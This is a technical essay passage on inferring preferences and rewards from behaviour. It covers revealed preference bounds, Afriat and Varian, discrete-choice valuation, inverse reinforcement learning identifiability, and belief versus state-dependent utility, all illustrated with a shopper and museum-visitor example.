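In the earlier example, Croft spent $16 on (2, 7) when beans cost $2. Suppose Croft instead spends $15 on (8, 3.5) at the same prices. (5, 5) would also have cost $15, so (8, 3.5) is at least as good as (5, 5). There is no contradiction, because at the original prices (8, 3.5) would have cost $11.50, which was more than Croft had.

We now know that 3.5 kilos of beans are enough when d = 3, so the range there shrinks from 2–5 to 2–3.5. They must also be enough for any larger d, because (15, 3.5) has more rice than (8, 3.5) and the same amount of beans. But at d = 10 the lower limit is still 0, so the range is 0–3.5.

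| Extra rice, d | Beans needed: $10 purchase only | Both purchases | Both purchases, if mixtures are no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9–5 | 4.9–5 | 4.9–4.95 |
| 1 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4–4.5 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–3.5 | 2–3.5 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 1–3.5 | 1–3.5 |
| 10 | 0–5 | 0–3.5 | 0–3.5 |

The last column adds the common assumption that if two bundles are both at least as good as (5, 5), any mixture of them is too. Every point on the straight line from (5, 5) to (8, 3.5) is then at least as good as (5, 5), which halves the range for small values of d but doesn't narrow it at d = 10.

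No set of purchases at ordinary prices could disprove this assumption. Suppose Croft likes bundles that are mostly rice or mostly beans and dislikes the mixtures in between. Croft will never buy one of those mixtures at a fixed price per kilo, because he can always afford a better bundle with more rice or more beans. Lahaie explains in *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis* that an observer can recover, at most, a version of the utility function with such dips filled in. The assumption therefore makes the estimates more precise without adding any testable prediction about purchases.

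Afriat's inequalities reproduce both ends of the range at d = 3. If we set U₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1 for the $10 purchase, they reduce to 0 ≤ U₂ ≤ 1.5, with λ₂ any positive number. For a kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, the function is

u(a, b) = min{a + b − 10, U₂ + λ₂(a + 2b − 15)}.

The bundle (5, 5) is exactly as good as (8, 3.5) when U₂ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, and exactly as good as (8, 2) when U₂ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 0.5.

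At d = 10, however, every function of this form makes 15 kilos of rice with no beans at least as good as (5, 5), so y is 0. The functions agree only because the construction continues in straight lines at the price ratios Croft has faced, so their agreement doesn't show that the purchases determine y. If Croft has almost no use for more than eight kilos of rice, y is close to 3.5, which also fits both purchases. Lahaie warns of a similar problem when the price per unit varies, as it does with bulk discounts. Afriat's construction then copies the shape of the price schedule, and the utility it gives to a bundle can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

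### Varian's bounds

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand, all without assuming a formula for utility. To recover preferences, we sort other bundles into those that must be better than a given bundle, those that must be worse, and those that could be either. Purchases show that one bundle is at least as good as another if a chain of them links the two, with each bundle bought when the next was affordable. A bundle must be better than the given one if it contains more than some bundle shown to be at least as good as the given one, or more than a mixture of such bundles. It must be worse if the buyer could have afforded it with money to spare when buying the given bundle or something no better. All the bundles exactly as good as the given one are in the third group.

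If the buyer never bought the given bundle, we have to consider every set of prices at which they might have bought it without creating a cycle. We then keep only the conclusions that hold for all of those prices.

Chains can raise the lower limit that the first two purchases left at 0. Suppose rice drops to 20 cents a kilo while beans cost $1, and Croft spends $4.40 on (7, 3). Croft could have bought (15, 1.4) for the same money, so (7, 3) is at least as good as that. Croft also chose (5, 5) at the original prices, when (7, 3) would have cost exactly $10, so (5, 5) is at least as good as (7, 3). At d = 10, Croft therefore needs at least 1.4 kilos of beans, and the range shrinks from 0–3.5 to 1.4–3.5. The lower limit rose because rice was cheap enough for Croft to afford 15 kilos. With about $10 to spend at prices close to the original ones, Croft could not have afforded such bundles, however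 many purchases we observed.

We can use the same reasoning to predict what Croft will buy. Suppose beans cost $1.50 and rice $1, and Croft has $13.25. If we ignore the earlier purchases, Croft might buy anywhere from 0 to 13.25 kilos of rice. If we use the $10 and $15 purchases and rule out any choice that would create a cycle, Croft must buy more than 3.5 kilos and at most 8.

But forecasts of purchases can be vague even when prices hardly change. Suppose rice rises to $1.10, beans stay at $1 and Croft has $10.50, just enough for (5, 5). Croft might buy anywhere from zero to five kilos of rice, because a buyer who finds the foods interchangeable will switch entirely to beans, while one who wants equal amounts will stay at (5, 5). This leaves little uncertainty about Croft's welfare, since Croft can still afford (5, 5) and no bundle Croft can now afford would have cost more than $10.50 at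 the old prices. When prices are similar, past purchases therefore allow a much more precise estimate of how well off the buyer can be than of what the buyer will choose.

The size of the budget also affects how much a purchase reveals. When beans cost $2, Croft needed $15 to afford (5, 5), so a purchase with only $14 would have put no upper limit on y. With $16, Croft might have bought (8.5, 3.75), which gives a looser limit than (8, 3.5). An observer who knows what Croft would buy at these prices with any income can pick out the purchase at exactly $15. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, estimate how purchases change with income at given prices, and use this to get the tightest possible bounds and a more demanding test of the axiom. This helps because when a household's income changes a lot between two purchases, the more expensive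 bundle was usually out of reach on the other occasion, so the two purchases can't contradict each other.

### When purchases fill the space

With enough purchases at varied enough prices, the undecided region can shrink to nothing. Chambers and colleagues credit the economist Andreu Mas-Colell with the classic 1978 result for budgets. He proved that if we keep fitting preferences to a sufficiently rich sequence of purchases, they converge on the only preferences that could explain the buyer's behaviour at all prices and incomes. His proof needs a condition at the boundary and another he called income-Lipschitz, which roughly means that a small change in income can change purchases by no more than some fixed multiple of that change.

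Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an experimenter who offers pairs of bundles that together cover the whole range, as in their results for gambles. For bundles of goods, they can replace the abstract restriction on the kinds of preference with two familiar assumptions. The first is that more of every good is strictly better. The second is a mild form of consistency: if A is at least as good as B, B is strictly better than C, and C is at least as good as D, then A is at least as good as D. Under these conditions, the preferences that fit the answers converge on the same limit, whichever of them the experimenter picks at each stage.

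This guarantee covers only the region that the questions fill. Chambers and colleagues point out that if the questions leave a gap, then for general kinds of preference, knowing every preference outside the gap isn't enough to work out those inside it. An experimenter who asks Croft about every combination of up to ten kilos of rice and ten of beans will learn Croft's preferences among those bundles, but won't learn how Croft values a hundred kilos of rice without a further assumption that connects large bundles to small ones.

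### How many purchases are enough

The limit results don't establish how long convergence takes, and without stronger assumptions there may be no limit on that time that holds for every buyer. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra studied this problem in 2006 using a standard framework from machine learning. An observer sees purchases at randomly drawn prices and budgets, then must predict purchases at others drawn in the same way. The sample complexity is the number of observations needed to guarantee a given accuracy with a given probability, whoever the buyer is and however the prices and budgets are drawn. According to Lahaie, Beigman and Vohra proved that this number is infinite if we assume only that utility is concave and rises with quantity.

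Suppose rice and beans each cost $1 a kilo, and Croft is given every budget from $10.00 to $11.00 in one-cent steps, each time spending all of it on one of the two foods. Every pattern of purchases passes Afriat's test, because a bundle bought with a larger budget is never affordable with a smaller one, so there can be no cycle of revealed preferences. An observer who has seen 50 of the 101 purchases therefore has no basis for predicting the other 51. With small enough steps, the remaining purchases are just as unpredictable however many the observer has seen.

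The budgets in this example are all nearly the same, so the distance between them doesn't explain the failure. Croft might buy only rice with $10.50 and only beans with $10.51. Mas-Colell's income-Lipschitz condition rules out buyers whose purchases keep jumping like this no matter how small the change in income. If the observer knew a limit on how fast purchases can change with prices and incomes, they could predict an unseen purchase from others near it.

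*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) traces a line of research on this forecasting problem back to Beigman and Vohra. One approach is to restrict the form of the utility function. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth) gives efficient methods for buyers with linear utility, who value each kilo of a good equally however much they already have. The methods also work for buyers whose utility is a sum of concave functions, one for each good, with limited curvature. The number of purchases required is then polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of goods.

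These guarantees apply to prices and budgets drawn in the same way as the observed ones. For others, knowing the right formula for the utility function may not be enough to predict purchases. Suppose Croft's utility is linear, rice costs $1 a kilo, and Croft buys only rice while beans cost between 80 cents and $1.20. We can infer that a kilo of beans is worth at most 0.8 kilos of rice to Croft, and we can predict every purchase in that price range. But if beans drop to 10 cents, we can't tell whether Croft will switch, because the observed purchases put no lower limit on what beans are worth to Croft.

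### Choices between separate options

In many important choices, such as those between hospitals, cars or public programmes, buyers can't adjust quantities a little at a time. Economists usually analyse these choices with noisy choice models, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the random errors. In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) argues that much of the models' precision comes from these assumptions. He instead requires choices to fit some utility function that is continuous, rises with money and other goods, and treats mixtures as no worse than the options mixed.

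Suppose a household would pay $20 to restore 10,000 damaged streams but refuses to pay $60 for 15,000. If every stream is worth the same, each thousand streams is worth between $2 and $4, so a programme for 45,000 is worth between $90 and $180. Without assuming equal value, the programme is still worth no more than $180. If it were worth more, then by the assumption about mixtures, the household would have accepted a third of the programme for a third of $180, which is the $60 offer it refused. But the lower limit falls to $20, because the household may care little about streams beyond the first 10,000.

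Banzhaf applies this method to a survey of residents in and around the Southern Appalachian Mountains, where acid rain has damaged streams, forests and bird populations. Each of the 1,512 respondents made up to six choices between doing nothing and one or two restoration programmes, which differed in their benefits and in the extra tax they would cost. To value a new programme, he adds a hypothetical choice about it to a household's record. He then finds the highest price at which the household could accept the programme, and the lowest at which it could refuse it, without contradicting its other answers.

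Banzhaf puts the average household's value for a programme that would restore 15,000 streams, 250,000 acres of forest and some of the lost birds between $44 and $210. A conventional model that allows tastes to vary between households gives a single figure of $49. This is very close to the bottom of Banzhaf's range, so someone who relied on it could miss the possibility that the programme is worth four times as much.

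Some households make contradictory choices, so the analysis has to allow for errors. But if errors can be any size, every utility function fits every set of choices. Banzhaf therefore looks for the functions that require the smallest total error, measured in dollars. In the survey, 88% of households require no error, and the average error is about 75 cents, compared with about $75 in the conventional model.

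The programme he values is well within the survey's range, which went up to 45,000 streams and 625,000 acres, so distance alone can't explain the wide range of values. Six questions per household leave a lot undecided even about familiar options. Better questions would help. In Banzhaf's simulations of a person with linear utility, the range almost disappears after 50 choices if the researcher bases each price on earlier answers. But if a household always picks the programme with the most restored streams, whatever the price, its choices put no upper limit on what those streams are worth to it. The researcher then has to choose a limit, which may become the top of the range.

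## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

A purchase is over once Croft has paid, but many choices matter mainly because of what they lead to. Someone who enrols at medical school may dislike studying and want to be a doctor, or may love studying and never intend to practise. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of such actions. (Reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding the actions that earn the most, given a reward.)

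At each step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, which fixes the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities are called transitions. A reward function R gives the agent R(s) for every step it spends in s, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The observer usually knows the transitions and the discount factor, sees the policy, and wants to find R.

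### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose the policy takes action a*(s) in each state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and follows this policy. The agent receives R(s) now and the value of the next state later, so if we write the values and rewards as lists with one entry per state,

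V = R + γP_a*V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R.

Each row of the matrix P_a* holds the transition probabilities from one state under the policy, and I is the identity matrix.

Now suppose the agent takes a different action a just once and then returns to the policy. It receives R(s) either way, so the change can only affect the next state. The policy is at least as good as this deviation if P_a*V ≥ P_aV in the row for that state. If no single deviation pays in any state, no series of deviations pays either, because the agent could drop the last one without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on. Putting the formula for V into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition:

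(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is a list of linear inequalities, like those for gambles. If R satisfies them, so does 10R. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, because both sides are zero. So does a reward of 7 everywhere, because every state then has the same value and it doesn't matter where the agent goes. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero reward degenerate, since it makes every other policy optimal too.

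Komanduru and Honorio also consider an observer who has to estimate the transitions from data. They show that the observer needs a number of observations that grows roughly with n² log(nk), for n states and k actions, to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal under the true transitions. This result assumes that some reward makes the policy strictly better than every deviation. The agent may still have a different reward, since many others would also make the policy optimal.

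### The locked door

Suppose Croft is in the entrance hall of a museum. Room A is on the left, room B is on the right, and room C is behind a locked door. Pushing the door leaves Croft in the hall. Once he enters a room, he stays there. We watch him arrive many times, and he always goes left.

Let γ = 0.9. A room that gives a reward of R(A) at every step for ever is then worth 10R(A). Comparing left with right gives 10R(A) ≥ 10R(B), so A is at least as good as B. If Croft pushed the door and then went left, he would spend an extra step in the hall, so his next state would be worth R(hall) + 9R(A) instead of 10R(A). This gives R(A) ≥ R(hall). These are the only conditions, and neither includes R(C).

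| | Hall | A | B | C | Door locked | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | Goes left | Goes left |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | Goes left | Goes to C |

The two rewards are the same for everything Croft could do while the door is locked, so no amount of watching him then would tell them apart. If the museum unlocks the door and a guide relies on reward 2 when reward 1 is correct, Croft ends up in a room he hates. His expected discounted reward from the hall falls from 9 to −90.

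Croft has never visited B or C, but we know something about B because he could have gone there. We would also learn something about C if pushing the door had even a small chance p of opening it. If the rewards for the hall and A are 0 and 1, then Croft's refusal to push implies that

R(C) ≤ 0.9 + 0.1/p.

When p is 1, C can be worth at most 1. When p is 1 in 100, the limit is 10.9, and when p is 1 in 1,000, it is 100.9. When the door is locked, Croft's actions put no upper limit on C's value, even if C is only a few metres from where Croft is standing.

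An algorithm may still assign a reward to C. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. They also penalised large rewards to keep the answer simple. R(C) has no effect on the margin in the museum, so the penalty sets it to zero. Unless the penalty is heavy enough to make every reward zero, A gets a positive reward, and the algorithm predicts, entirely because of the penalty, that Croft will ignore C when the door opens.

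### What noisy behaviour adds

An optimal agent's choices only show which action is best. As with gambles, an agent that sometimes takes worse actions also gives the observer evidence about how much worse they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that receives a bonus for being unpredictable, with a weight λ. Its rewards f(s, a) may depend on the action as well as the state. They show that the agent takes action a in state s with probability

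π(a|s) = exp([f(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)]/λ),

where s' is the next state and V now includes the bonus. For a one-off choice, this is the noisy choice model from the section on gambles, with β = 1/λ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v gives a reward that produces the same policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state.

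To see why v has no effect on behaviour, add up its contribution along any path:

[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + …

Everything cancels except v(s₀), which the agent gets whatever it does. Suppose v is 1,000 for room B and zero elsewhere. Going right from the hall then gives Croft 900 less reward, and each step in B gives 100 more. At a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 100 per step starting one step from now is worth exactly 900, so Croft has no reason to act differently even though the rewards have changed enormously.

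The observer therefore can't separate how much Croft likes an action from how much he likes its consequences. If he goes left nine times as often as right and λ = 1, then the total value of going left is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. He might prefer room A, or he might just enjoy turning left. According to Cao and colleagues, many existing methods avoid this problem by tacitly assuming that v is constant, which amounts to treating the agent as if it ignored the future.

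If we assume, as Ng and Russell did, that rewards depend only on the state, then turning left can't be enjoyable in itself. The whole 2.2 must come from the rooms, so the reward in A must be about 0.24 higher per step than in B. But this assumption doesn't help us infer the reward in C.

The formula contains π(a|s) for every state, so the observer needs to know how the agent behaves in all of them. The observer can estimate this by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. A noisy agent takes every action occasionally, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, but this may take a long time. If λ = 1 and an action is worse than the best one by 14, the agent takes it less than once for every million times it takes the best one. Croft never enters C, so the observer has no actions to count there. Even with a complete record of how he would behave inside C, the observer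 could only rank his actions there against each other, because v(C) would still be free.

### What each kind of data leaves open

An observer can learn about rewards from people's behaviour or by asking them to compare two sequences of events. Developers often train AI systems on such comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) classify these sources by what each would leave undecided about the reward even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

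Two kinds of change to the reward account for much of what behaviour leaves undetermined. Potential shaping adds rewards and penalties that cancel along every path, like the penalty for entering B and the rewards for staying there. Redistribution raises the reward for some results of an action and lowers it for others, without changing the action's average reward.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
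|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy agent's policy in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The paths a noisy agent takes | Potential shaping, redistribution, and any reward for steps the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from the start | Potential shaping with the same v in every starting state, and any reward for steps the agent can't reach |
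| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole paths, plus the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Any reward for impossible steps |

The comparisons in the last row can tell us about C despite the locked door. Part of a path can begin anywhere, so we could ask Croft to compare ten minutes in C with ten minutes in A. Staying in C is a possible step, even though he can't get there from the hall. The remaining ambiguity covers only steps that can't happen from any starting point, such as walking from A to C through the wall. However, Croft has to answer without having been inside C, and the result assumes that his answers reflect the reward he would act on. It also relies on the exact formula for the noise, because the observer uses the frequency of each answer to work out the size of the difference in reward.

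Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what we want to do with the reward. By Skalse and colleagues' test, it is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer to our question. Most of these data sources pass if we want an optimal policy for the environment we observed. We might be wrong about C, but that doesn't matter while the door is locked. Comparisons without noise are an exception because they give only the order of the paths. That isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain results, just as ranking three snacks didn't reveal which gambles Croft would take.

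The same ambiguity can become serious in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues say that if the agent can reach very different states there, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. They also prove that much smaller changes to the environment can cause problems. Suppose a lift in the museum hall takes Croft to A or B with equal probability. An extra reward of 1,000 for arriving in A by lift and −1,000 for arriving in B by lift averages to zero, so his behaviour can't rule it out. If the museum adjusts the lift to go to A 51% of the time, the same extra reward averages 20, which is more than the 9 Croft gets by walking to A.

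More generally, wherever the transitions change, we can pick any average reward for the actions there and find a reward function that produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. This requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If we assume that they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is no longer possible and the lift causes no difficulty. That assumption seems reasonable for most museum visitors, but it would still leave R(C) undetermined.

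### Learning from several environments

We could separate immediate rewards from later ones by watching two agents who want the same things but differ in patience. Let x be how much more Croft enjoys turning left than turning right, and let r be how much more A pays per step than B. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between left turns and right turns is

x + rγ/(1 − γ).

This is x + 9r at γ = 0.9 and x + r at γ = 0.5. Suppose a patient visitor chooses left over right 90% of the time and an impatient one does so 35% of the time. Then x + 9r = 2.20 and x + r = −0.62, so r is about 0.35 and x is about −0.97. Both visitors prefer room A and dislike turning left, but for the impatient one, the room doesn't make up for the turn.

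Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing two noisy agents with the same rewards identifies those rewards, up to an added constant, if the agents' discount factors or transitions differ in a suitable way. Each agent has an unknown value function, which gives two unknowns per state, but each combination of state and action gives an equation. The equations need to be different enough to rule out every solution in which both functions vary between states.

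Changing the discount factor doesn't unlock the door, so R(C) fails this test however many visitors we watch. Unlocking the door reveals how C compares with the hall. But if the museum changes nothing else, we still can't tell whether Croft likes turning left or likes room A, because turning left leads to A in both environments. Swapping A and B would settle that. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the observed agents' behaviour to identify the reward, which is easy to check with standard linear algebra. It also gives conditions under which their behaviour is enough to plan for a new environment even when the reward is partly unknown.

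The differences need to be large enough to measure. If the two visitors' discount factors were 0.90 and 0.91, the same error in the observed frequencies would cause about seven times as much error in r as it does with 0.9 and 0.5. It may also be hard to find two people who differ in patience but have the same tastes.

A deadline can provide a similar comparison with only one person. With one step left before closing time, Croft's choice between left and right depends only on which way he prefers to turn, but with ten steps left it also depends on the rooms. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent's deadline and final reward are known, and its other rewards don't change over time, its behaviour can reveal those other rewards up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state and to divide its time between the states in enough different ways.

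An experimenter who can design the environments can do much better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the experimenter can choose any transitions, the number of environments required grows only with log(d/ε), for d states and a permitted error of ε. This is similar to searching for an indifference point by halving the remaining range. For example, we could fit the museum with a machine that takes Croft to C with probability p and to B otherwise, and adjust p until he is indifferent between using it and walking to A. Amin and Singh also consider experimenters who can use only some environments or see only a few demonstrations in each, and give a method for choosing the most useful ones. But the experimenter has to be able to take Croft to C, because rearranging the other rooms won't reveal what he thinks of it.

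### When the observer's model is wrong

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse's summary *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes what happens when the observer is wrong about this. Some errors do little harm. Suppose the observer assumes a noisy agent that makes serious mistakes less often than slight ones, but the real agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The inferred reward will still have the correct optimal policies in that environment. If the observer is wrong only about how noisy the agent is, the inferred reward will even rank every policy correctly.

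Mistakes about the discount factor are much more dangerous. The change described earlier subtracted 900 from the reward for entering B and added 100 to the reward at each later step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 thinks that this change makes no difference to Croft, and so can't tell whether his reward includes it. If his discount factor is actually 0.91, the added rewards are worth 1,011, and the change makes going to B more attractive by 111. We could make this error as large as we like by scaling up both amounts.

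Mistakes about transitions can be just as bad. An observer who doesn't know that the door is locked will conclude from Croft's behaviour that he likes A at least as much as C. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that even mild mistakes about the discount factor or the transitions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't imply that every small mistake has such a large effect, and a believable limit on the size of the rewards would rule out the most extreme cases.

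People may not have a single discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. In advance, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so this person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home, which has a reward of 0. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor would have to conclude that this person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount in this way, behaviour can be insufficient to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the observer's model is right.

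### Acting on a learned reward

Someone planning for a new environment has to choose a policy even when the feasible set contains several rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. They also use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task.

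Suppose the door to C is now open, and an app has to choose a room for Croft. A gives him a reward of 0.6 per step, but C's reward is known only to be between 0 and 1. If the app always chooses A, Croft could lose up to 0.4 per step compared with the better room. If it always chooses C, he could lose up to 0.6. To keep the largest possible expected loss as small as it can be, the app should choose C with probability 0.4, which limits the loss to 0.24 per step. But if C's reward could be as low as −100, the app should choose C only about 0.4% of the time. The answer depends heavily on the assumed lower limit, which can't be inferred from Croft's behaviour. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli suggest a different rule, which selects a kind of "average" policy, but no rule of this sort makes the data more informative about C.

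Similar trouble can arise when the data do include C. Suppose the app learns rewards from the ratings of a thousand visitors, of whom 999 went to A and one went to C. On a scale from −1 to 1, the true reward is 0.9 for A and −1 for C. The app learns A's reward exactly but gives C a reward of 1. Its average error on the data is only about 0.002, because almost none of the data come from C. But the app then sends everyone to C, which has the highest learned reward, so an error that applied to one visitor in the data now applies to all of them, and each loses 1.9 per step compared with A.

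The same thing can happen whenever the data rarely cover the steps taken by some bad policy. Suppose those steps make up a share δ of the data, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A learned reward could equal 1 on those steps and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be at most 2δ, but no policy could score higher than the bad one. A test on more data of the same kind would probably show a small average error too. So if we accept any learned reward whose average error is below a level fixed in advance, we can't rule out a bad result unless the data cover every bad policy well enough.

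There is a guarantee in the other direction if the data cover every step. Let m be the share of the data that comes from the rarest combination of state and action. An average error of ε then means that no single reward is wrong by more than ε/m. The value of any policy is wrong by at most ε/(m(1 − γ)), so the policy that looks best is worse than the true best by at most

2ε/(m(1 − γ)).

A small enough training error therefore guarantees a small loss, but the error may have to be extremely small. If γ = 0.9 and the rarest step makes up one millionth of the data, the average error must be below 0.00000005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. If some step never appears in the data, m is 0 and there is no guarantee.

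Developers can reduce the danger by penalising policies that depart from the behaviour in the data. One common penalty compares the logarithms of each action's probability under the policy and in the data. If one visitor in a thousand chose C, the penalty for always choosing C would be log 1,000, or about 6.9, multiplied by a weight the developers set. This protects visitors only if the penalty exceeds the gain that the app mistakenly predicts from C. Increasing the weight makes that more likely, but it also keeps the app closer to what visitors already do, even where it has correctly learned that they could do better.

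## Beliefs, mistakes and the description of options

So far, we have assumed that Croft knows his way around the museum. Suppose instead that he wrongly believes the door to room C is locked. He'll walk past it on every visit, even if C is the room he would like best. An observer who assumes he knows the door is open will conclude that he likes A at least as much as C, and further visits will seem to confirm it.

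An observer inferring an agent's values from its behaviour has to make assumptions about what the agent believes, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and which outcomes count as the same from one choice to the next, even if the record of behaviour is complete. A wrong assumption can fit every recorded choice and cause problems only when circumstances change.

### Belief multiplied by value

Suppose Croft would give up a snack with a utility of 5 for a raffle ticket, but nothing better. One observer thinks Croft sees a 50% chance of winning a prize with a utility of 10. Another thinks he sees a 10% chance of winning a prize with a utility of 50. If losing is worth nothing, the ticket's expected utility is 5 either way, so the observers make the same predictions about what Croft would trade for it. Then the organisers announce that half the tickets win, and Croft believes them. The first observer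 still puts the ticket's expected utility at 5, but the second now puts it at 25.

The problem is larger for sequences of actions. In a museum with four states and three actions in each, the observer already has to infer 12 rewards from 8 independent numbers. If the visitor's beliefs about where each action leads are also unknown, there are another 36 probabilities to find. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities, and the observer can estimate those from data (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). This assumption is plausible for a commuter on a familiar route, but it fails when Croft is wrong about the door.

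We can also assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis, where the reward is more obvious than in most situations outside sport. The researchers assumed that the server got a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each serve affected their chances of winning.

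### Measuring beliefs with known chances

Savage could derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone because his theory gives each consequence the same utility whatever the state of the world. A commenter on the online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* describes a simple way to measure belief on that assumption. Suppose someone prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a lottery with a 60% chance of A (and B otherwise) and a bet that gives A if some event happens and B if it doesn't. They must then think the event has a 60% chance of happening.

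The method fails if utility is state-dependent, meaning that the same consequence is worth more in some states than in others. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) discusses the wife's problem, in which a woman's husband is ill and may not recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovering, and that an extra $100 has a utility of 3 to her if he recovers and 1 if he dies. A bet that pays $100 if he recovers is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her. A lottery that pays $100 with a known chance q, whatever happens to him, is worth q × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 2q. She is indifferent between the two when q is 0.75, so the observer wrongly concludes that she thinks he has a 75% chance of recovering.

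No further bets would expose the mistake. A woman who really thought the chance was 75%, and for whom $100 had a utility of 2 in either case, would value every bet of this kind identically. In general, an agent with beliefs p(s) and utilities u_s values an act f at

Σ p(s)·u_s(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s. If we replace p with any other beliefs q that don't rule out a state, and replace each u_s with (p(s)/q(s))·u_s, every product stays the same. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) concludes that choices between acts can't identify beliefs. They can show whether some utility function that ignores the state would fit the agent's preferences, but not whether that function is the agent's own.

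The two explanations predict different choices once the woman's belief is fixed. Suppose a doctor convinces her that her husband has a 40% chance. If $100 is worth the same to her in either case, she'll now be indifferent between the bet and a known 40% chance of $100. If its utilities are 3 and 1, she'll be indifferent between the bet and a known 67% chance.

We also can't tell from her bets whether she wants him to recover. Raising or lowering her utility by 1,000 in the state where he lives would change the value of every bet by the same amount. An observer would have to watch choices that affect his chances, such as whether she pays for a treatment. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) shows that hypothetical preferences that satisfy certain conditions can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. We might ask the woman to compare having $100, supposing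 her husband recovers, with having $200, supposing he dies. Nobody can offer her that choice, so we would have to rely on what she says she prefers.

### The wax apple

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference theory because people can be wrong about their options. Someone who prefers apples to bananas may take the banana if they mistakenly think the apple is wax. Hausman concludes that choices reveal preferences only when combined with beliefs.

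In *Objects of revealed preference*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that economists' theories already allow for this, at least in principle. The ordinal theory assumes that people know what they are choosing. Savage's theory represents taking the apple as an act that yields an apple if it's real and a lump of wax if it isn't. This also covers someone who merely suspects that the apple is wax. If a real apple has a utility of 1, a banana 0.6 and a wax apple 0, Croft should take the banana whenever he thinks the chance of a real apple is below 60%.

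Schwarz still thinks that Hausman has found a real difficulty. To represent Croft's act in this way, we need a description of it that makes sense in every state Croft considers possible. "Taking an apple" won't do, because in one of those states there is no apple. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" works better. But if Croft gives a small probability to his arms having just become paralysed, there is a state in which he can't do that either, and Schwarz doesn't know of a description that always works. I think this problem is minor for fruit but more serious for unfamiliar options, where the observer knows little about how the agent pictures them.

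### Values about things nobody observes

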